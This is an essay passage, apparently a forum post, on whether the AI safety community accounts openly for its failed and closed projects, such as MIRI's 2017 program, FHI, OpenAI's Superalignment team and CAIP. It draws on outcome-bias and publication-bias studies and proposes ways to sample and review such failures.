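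Lack of time may explain much of the silence. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) argued that the field needs more grantmakers. He estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants, and that together they direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If the total were $300 million, each would be responsible for $5 million to $10 million on average. They also look for founders and help design new projects. If his numbers are even roughly right, it isn't surprising that applicants wait months and then get a one-line answer.

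CAIP's director thought the problem was method as much as time. He claimed that the major funders apply no formal criteria to most applications for AI governance work, and that written scoring sheets would help correct their biases. He sent the post to the five largest institutional donors a week before publishing it. Several people corrected details, but he reported that none of the corrections changed his main point. A scoring sheet might not have saved CAIP, and it could easily penalize unusual projects, but with one the staff would at least have learned what the funders thought was wrong while there was still time to fix it.

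When funders don't explain their decisions, other people guess at the reasons. The donor who was considering AI Safety Support took LTFF's delay as a warning. In the discussion about CAIP, one reader was wary of giving to a group that every other major funder had passed over, because such groups are more likely to have hidden problems. This is sensible for one donor, but if enough donors think this way, a refusal made for an ordinary reason can end a good project. Another reader suggested that funders who had no serious objection to CAIP could say so publicly, as one grantmaker had already done for Lightcone, the organization that runs LessWrong.

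## Does the field account for its past selectively?

The table shows how fully outsiders can answer the five questions about each of the eight endings. "Yes" means they can find a reasonably complete answer, and "partly" means they can find part of one.

| Ending | What people tried | Cost | Findings | Why it ended | What to do differently | Who gave most of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
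| MIRI's 2017 program | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | MIRI's leaders and staff |
| FHI | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Former staff and a journalist |
| Superalignment team | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No | Its researchers and the press |
| AISafety.com | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Its founder |
| AI Safety Support | Partly | No | No | Yes | Partly | Its head |
| CAIP | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | A former employee and the director |
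| Coordinal | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Its founder |
| GPI | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | The institute |

Nobody has given a full answer on cost for any of them. MIRI's program, FHI and the Superalignment team together have two full answers out of a possible 15, both for FHI, while the other five have 11 out of 25. The grades are rough, and size probably accounts for some of the gap, since a founder can explain a tiny startup more easily than anyone can explain an institute with 40 staff.

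A low score isn't enough to show selective accounting. Someone who accuses the field of it has to defend four premises:

1. These endings mattered.
2. The accounts leave out what outsiders need to judge the decisions.
3. Legitimate reasons don't explain everything that is missing.
4. People in the field examined other decisions of similar weight much more closely.

The accusation depends mostly on the last premise, because the other three would also be true of a field that explained all its failures equally badly.

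### Importance, omissions and excuses

A skeptic could say the endings were too small to matter. MIRI's program cost about $3 million a year at the high estimate, well under 1 percent of what the former CAIP employee thinks the field now spends. Much of FHI's research continued elsewhere. MIRI's program was also looking for an alternative to the methods behind every leading AI model, so its failure did not change how companies build AI.

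But a failed program can matter for what it teaches. Readers of *What just happened?*, a retrospective on AI alignment by the researcher Richard Ngo, argued in the comments about whether intelligence has a simple underlying theory, as motion does in physics. One thought intelligence was probably too complicated to have one. Another replied that hardly anyone had seriously tried to find such a theory, apart from MIRI and a few academics. If that's right, MIRI's program is one of very few pieces of evidence on a question researchers still disagree about, and almost none of those researchers can examine it. The Superalignment team mattered for a different reason: it was a leading AI company's main public plan for controlling superintelligence. The premise holds for the three main cases, though less clearly for the smaller ones.

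The accounts may also seem good enough already. MIRI said its program had largely failed, and a donor could decide that this was all they needed to know. Baron and Hershey give this view some support. They distinguish between information that only the decision maker had, information that only the later judge has (usually the outcome), and information that both have. A judge who knows only the outcome can reasonably suspect that a bad one came from a bad decision.

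That suspicion is a poor substitute for an explanation, because it applies equally to a careful team that had bad luck and a careless one. To tell them apart, outsiders need to know what the decision makers knew, which is mostly what's missing. They don't have the odds of success MIRI gave itself, OpenAI's schedule for delivering the promised compute, or whatever the faculty wrote when it reviewed FHI in 2022. The premise that there was no full postmortem holds for these cases and for GPI, but not for Coordinal, where readers can see most of what the founder was thinking.

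The reasons for leaving things out are harder to assess, because several may apply at once and some of the missing figures may never have existed. A MIRI employee described the organization's money as a fixed budget for administration plus a pool that staff can use fairly freely, so perhaps nobody calculated what each project cost.

But an estimate would be easy to make. To use invented figures, a program that employed ten people for three years at $200,000 a year each, including overheads, cost about $6 million. According to the same employee, information hazards aren't why the budgets are missing. Commercial secrecy could justify OpenAI withholding its total compute, but the company could say whether the Superalignment team got its share without telling competitors much. So this premise holds too, mainly because budgets are easy to estimate. It doesn't show that anyone is hiding anything,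 since an organization may leave out a budget because few people asked for it.

### Who gets examined closely

Redwood Research, a nonprofit founded in 2021 to do technical alignment research, is a good test of the last premise because it is similar in size to MIRI's program and people did examine it closely. In 2023, an anonymous account called Omega published a long assessment of it in *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*. Redwood had received just over $21 million that Omega knew of, about $14 million of it for its own operations. That is a little more than the high estimate for MIRI's program.

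The critics counted Redwood's researchers, reviewed its published projects and compared its budget and salaries with those of university labs. They thought its output was underwhelming for the money and that it had too few senior machine learning researchers. They also discussed Redwood's failed attempt to train a language model never to write a passage in which someone gets hurt, partly by searching for prompts that made it fail and training it on those. Redwood's staff reported in 2022 that they had fallen well short of this goal, since even randomly chosen prompts still produced failures.

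The critics said this was unsurprising, given almost ten years of failed attempts at similar problems. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised Redwood, answered that the team had chosen the problem well but made mistakes in execution. It had taken on two ambitious goals at once, though it cared mainly about one. When it later worked on simpler versions, it took several months to decide to stop, which it should have done in one or two. Part of the delay came from the team not knowing the existing research.

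Soares couldn't say whether MIRI's 2017 program failed because of poor execution or a flawed theory. People could debate a similar question about Redwood's project in a comment thread because they knew its aims and results, and an adviser was willing to discuss them. Nobody outside MIRI can debate this about MIRI's program.

The comparison isn't entirely fair. Redwood was still operating and raising money in 2023, so criticism could change what it did next. The critics could also send it a draft and get corrections. It makes sense to spend more time on an organization that can still improve than on one that has closed, or on a program its leaders have given up.

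The critics' choice of targets also does not suggest that they were protecting their friends. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* covered organizations that had received more than $10 million a year, according to its installment on Conjecture, an AI safety company. The series left out MIRI and OpenAI because others had already criticized both.

There is plenty of other self-criticism. One interviewer asked 17 AI safety experts about the community's big mistakes. Nine mentioned too much reliance on abstract argument, eight said the community was too insular, and five thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind existed. These counts include only the people who raised each subject, so they don't measure what the others thought about it. Ajeya Cotra, who has worked at Open Philanthropy, thought MIRI and some others had been too secretive, and she took secrecy as a sign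 of weak results because secret work gets little outside feedback. Evan Hubinger, another researcher, defended MIRI's theoretical work, noting that there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on at the time.

In his retrospective, Ngo examines particular decisions in more detail. He criticizes Open Philanthropy for its early support of OpenAI and argues that alignment researchers ended up advancing AI's capabilities, which is the subject of a second post, also called *What just happened?*. In a passage quoted in *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, he warned that people now trust Anthropic too much, as they once trusted OpenAI. The writer of the most popular comment on the first post complained that Ngo had been too easy on MIRI. Ngo was frustrated that the comment had so little to do with his post.

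The last premise is false as a claim about the whole field. MIRI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Open Philanthropy all get a lot of criticism from people close to them. Journalists have investigated the Superalignment team, and Ough's work on FHI is more thorough than anything written about Redwood. Decisions to start or fund AI companies probably had larger effects than any of these endings, so they deserve more attention.

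A narrower version is more convincing. If the field is selective about its past, it gives more attention to arguments about what it should believe than to the details of work it has finished. Most of the criticism concerns broad strategy or organizations that are still operating. People have argued for years about whether MIRI's general approach made sense, but hardly anyone has examined the particular program on which it may have spent as much as $12 million. GPI's closure seems to have received even less attention.

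### Possible causes

Confidentiality is the obvious explanation for MIRI's missing findings, but it doesn't always prevent a good account. Elverlin also kept his startup quiet, yet he described its failure in detail. GPI, by contrast, published research for years but gave no public reason for closing.

Dependence on funders could cause silence in two ways. People who need grants or jobs may avoid criticizing anyone influential. The Conjecture critique says that its writers would have liked to sign it but thought this would be professionally unwise. An organization may also see little reason to explain itself publicly if its main funder already knows about its work. Redwood fits this pattern. Its critics believed it never published a significant part of its research, but many Open Philanthropy staff worked in the office it ran, and one of the funder's chief executives sat on its board. CAIP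 fits neither pattern, since its director criticized the major funders at length even though former staff might still need their money.

Former staff may examine their own conduct less when they can blame an outside party. FHI is the clearest example, since its final report is much more specific about the faculty's faults than about the institute's own. But MIRI had nobody outside to blame, and its account still gave little detail.

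When a program's alumni are successful, its closure can look like the completion of its mission. After FHI closed, its former researchers were working across the field, and Bostrom could plausibly write that it had served its purpose. GPI's director made a similar point about her own subject. OpenAI's Superalignment team also had well-known researchers, but nobody mistook its end for a success, partly because one of its leaders had just said publicly that the company was neglecting safety.

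The last possibility is that people rarely investigate failures that do no visible harm. Baron and Hershey remarked that we don't usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turn out well. A research program that produces nothing has failed, but it has no victims. Ngo defended MIRI's older plan on roughly this ground, saying that it "failed gracefully" because it called for solving theoretical problems before building anything. That is a good quality in a plan, but it also makes the failure easy to ignore. Coordinal is the counterexample, because it harmed nobody and its founder still wrote the fullest account of all.

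None of these causes explains every thin account, and none explains well why the cost is missing. Another factor may be whether someone who had been there could publish without asking an employer. That was true in all four cases in the table with a full answer about why the effort ended. But this can't be the whole explanation either, since Soares was running MIRI when he wrote his statement. The table has only eight cases, so this pattern is only a reason to look at more.

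### How people judge failures

Anyone who publishes a frank account of a failure has to worry about how readers will judge it. In their first experiment, Baron and Hershey asked 20 University of Pennsylvania students to rate the decision in each of 15 short medical cases from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite choice inexcusable).

One case was about a 55-year-old man with chest pain. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients died from it. His doctor decided to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched cases, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70 points. The researchers asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but good outcomes still raised their ratings.

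The last of the five experiments tested whether a good result could make people prefer a worse decision maker. A class of 111 students imagined that a partner was choosing between two decks of cards, and that a red card would win them $20 each. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown mix. In one version, the partner drew from the unknown deck, lost, and switched to the half-red deck, which was sensible. In another, the partner won on that first draw and switched anyway, which made less sense because the red card suggested that the unknown deck might have many more. After the partner won, 13 students became more willing to let that person choose for them and one became less willing. After the partner lost, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

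The original study had only twenty students, but its result has held up. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart operation case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. Ratings for the success and failure versions differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings vary from person to person), and by 0.64 among people who said that outcomes shouldn't count. The gap in the original study was 0.21 to 0.53, although the two designs aren't directly comparable.

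Readers of postmortems probably have the same bias, since they also know how things turned out. But unlike the students in the first experiment, outsiders don't know the odds of MIRI's bet, so a low opinion of it may be a reasonable guess from little evidence rather than a bias. Baron and Hershey also didn't test how people judge their own decisions, so their results are little evidence of whether people writing postmortems will be too hard or too easy on themselves.

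The bias gives people a reason to keep quiet about failure, though perhaps a weaker one than they expect. In the fourth experiment, students who thought outcomes shouldn't count predicted each doctor's future competence on a scale of 0 to 100, and a bad outcome lowered the prediction by only 3.4 points on average. If funders react similarly, an applicant might gain more by explaining a failure well than they lose from the failure itself. No one seems to have tested this with funders.

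### Which failures researchers write up

Unpublished research is usually difficult to study because nobody has a list of it. In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (2014), Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits studied a case where a list existed. A program backed by the National Science Foundation ran survey experiments for researchers chosen by competition, and kept a record of every experiment. The team searched for papers from the experiments run between 2002 and 2012, then emailed the researchers behind more than 100 studies it couldn't trace. It could classify 221 studies by whether the results supported the researchers' hypotheses.

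| Support for the hypotheses | Studies | Never written up | Written but unpublished | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little or none (null) | 48 | 31 (65%) | 7 | 10 |
| Mixed | 82 | 10 (12%) | 32 | 40 |
| Strong | 91 | 4 (4%) | 31 | 56 |

Most of the null results never reached a journal. Once researchers had written a paper, strong results did not make it significantly more likely to be published. Journals or other publishers accepted 10 of the 17 papers with null results (59 percent) and 56 of the 87 with strong results (64 percent).

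Twenty-six researchers explained in detail why they hadn't written up a null result. Fifteen thought the result had no chance of publication, even if they found it interesting. Nine had moved on to other projects. The remaining two had eventually published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller, less representative samples.

A follow-up, *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments* (2025), found that the problem was much smaller in later studies from the same program, though researchers were still less likely to write up insignificant results than significant ones. In a 2023 draft of the follow-up, *Knowledge Production Processes*, Moniz, Druckman and Freese reported that researchers had not written up 28 percent of insignificant results, compared with 8 percent of significant ones; the published figures may differ. They thought the earlier study and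 the wider push for open science had probably both helped.

These survey experiments are quite different from the closure of an institute. Each is short and has a fairly clear result, and its author usually still has a job. The comparison works best for MIRI's program and Redwood's unpublished research, where someone chose whether to write about the work. It is of little use for FHI, where much of the missing information belongs to the faculty, or for a company that controls what its staff can publish.

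Ordinary academics with no secrets to protect are often silent about their failures, so thin accounts of closed AI safety programs probably wouldn't show that the field is unusually evasive. People may also be deterred more by the reaction they expect than by how readers actually respond. MIRI's income rose after it admitted failure, and readers mostly thanked the people who explained the smaller closures, but someone deciding whether to write a postmortem may not know that.

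### The sampling problem

Franco and colleagues knew about all 48 null results in their sample, so they could calculate that 65 percent were never written up. Nobody can calculate a similar figure from the eight endings in the table. It includes the three main cases because their accounts looked thin, four others because somebody had explained them, and GPI largely because of its connection to FHI.

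If 100 AI safety projects ended and 80 of them left good accounts (both numbers are invented), a critic looking for suspicious gaps could write a long, accurate article about the other 20. Readers would then think that thin accounts were normal. A search for postmortems has the opposite bias, because it mostly finds projects that published one, and projects that closed without any announcement are hard to notice.

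A fair sample would have to start from a list made before anyone knew which projects would fail. Grant databases are probably the best source. A researcher could take every AI safety grant above $100,000 that the main funders made between 2017 and 2022, work out which projects had ended by 2024, and choose 60 of those at random. Two people could then separately grade each project on the five questions, using whatever its staff had published within two years of the end. They should also email the staff, as Franco and colleagues did, because some accounts are hard to find.

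If half of the 60 had thin accounts, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way. That's precise enough to distinguish a field where most accounts are thin from one where few are, but not to compare small groups of projects, such as those that closed for lack of money and those that a host shut down.

Grant records would miss the Superalignment team, which a company paid for, and might miss MIRI's program because the organization survived. The researcher would need to look for closures and also ask grantees what work they had dropped. To test for selective accounting, the study would also need to compare how much outsiders had written about ended projects with how much they had written about decisions that involved similar amounts of money but didn't end in closure. A sample of ended projects from another small research field would show whether AI safety accounts for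 its past any worse than that field does.

### What a postmortem costs and who else could review a failure

A postmortem takes time that staff could spend on something else. Omega reported that the Redwood critique took at least 50 hours. At $100 an hour, that would be $5,000, or about 0.1% of even the low estimate for MIRI's program. People inside a project would spend less time on research than outside critics do, and more on getting colleagues and lawyers to agree.

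A full technical write-up is much more expensive than a short account. Redwood's critics guessed that writing up research takes 10 to 20 percent of a project's time. At that rate, writing up MIRI's program would have cost between $0.4 million and $2.5 million, which is a lot to spend on ideas its leaders had given up on. They could reasonably refuse to do the write-up and publish a few pages instead.

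Legal risk and information hazards are harder to weigh. An author who leaves out names or technical details can at least say so, which tells readers what kind of information is missing. That doesn't help when even outlining a method would be dangerous.

Postmortems might also discourage bold work. In his reply to Redwood's critics, Steinhardt wrote that someone could always tell a convincing story about why an ambitious project was bound to fail. People had advised him against many of his most successful projects on the same grounds. A reader of the Conjecture critique argued similarly that judging labs by their early output would push researchers toward small, safe steps.

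This objection is serious, because the value of a bold approach doesn't depend on any single result. A funder that backs ten unrelated projects, each with a one-in-ten chance of success, will see all ten fail about a third of the time. The best protection is probably to write down the odds at the start. Elverlin gave his startup a 20 percent chance, so its failure isn't evidence that he was foolish. Without a record, a project's founder can claim afterwards that it was always a long shot, and critics can claim that it was always hopeless.

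Confidential review avoids some of these problems. A funder could read the internal documents, interview former staff and record what it learned without publishing anything dangerous or defamatory. Funders can also insist on such a review. Franco and colleagues suggested that funders could penalize researchers who don't write up the work they were paid for. One way is to make a small final payment depend on a short report, though for a $50,000 grant the report should fit on a page.

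Funders who review projects they funded are partly reviewing themselves. A grantmaker who backed a failed project has reason to call it a good bet, and one who refused to renew it has reason to say the opposite. At Redwood, the funder was also represented on the board. Staff who hope for another grant may not be frank with the funder. An outside reviewer, paid a fixed fee whatever the conclusion, would have fewer conflicts of interest but would need time to learn the subject and permission to see the files.

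Either kind of review helps a researcher who has the same idea five years later only if some of it becomes public. For MIRI's program, an outside reviewer could read everything and release a single page. The reviewer could report how many people worked on the program, how many months it ran, its approximate cost and the odds of success MIRI's leaders had in mind when they began. The reviewer could also say which of Soares's three causes the evidence best supports, and whether another team should avoid the idea or ask MIRI for the notes.
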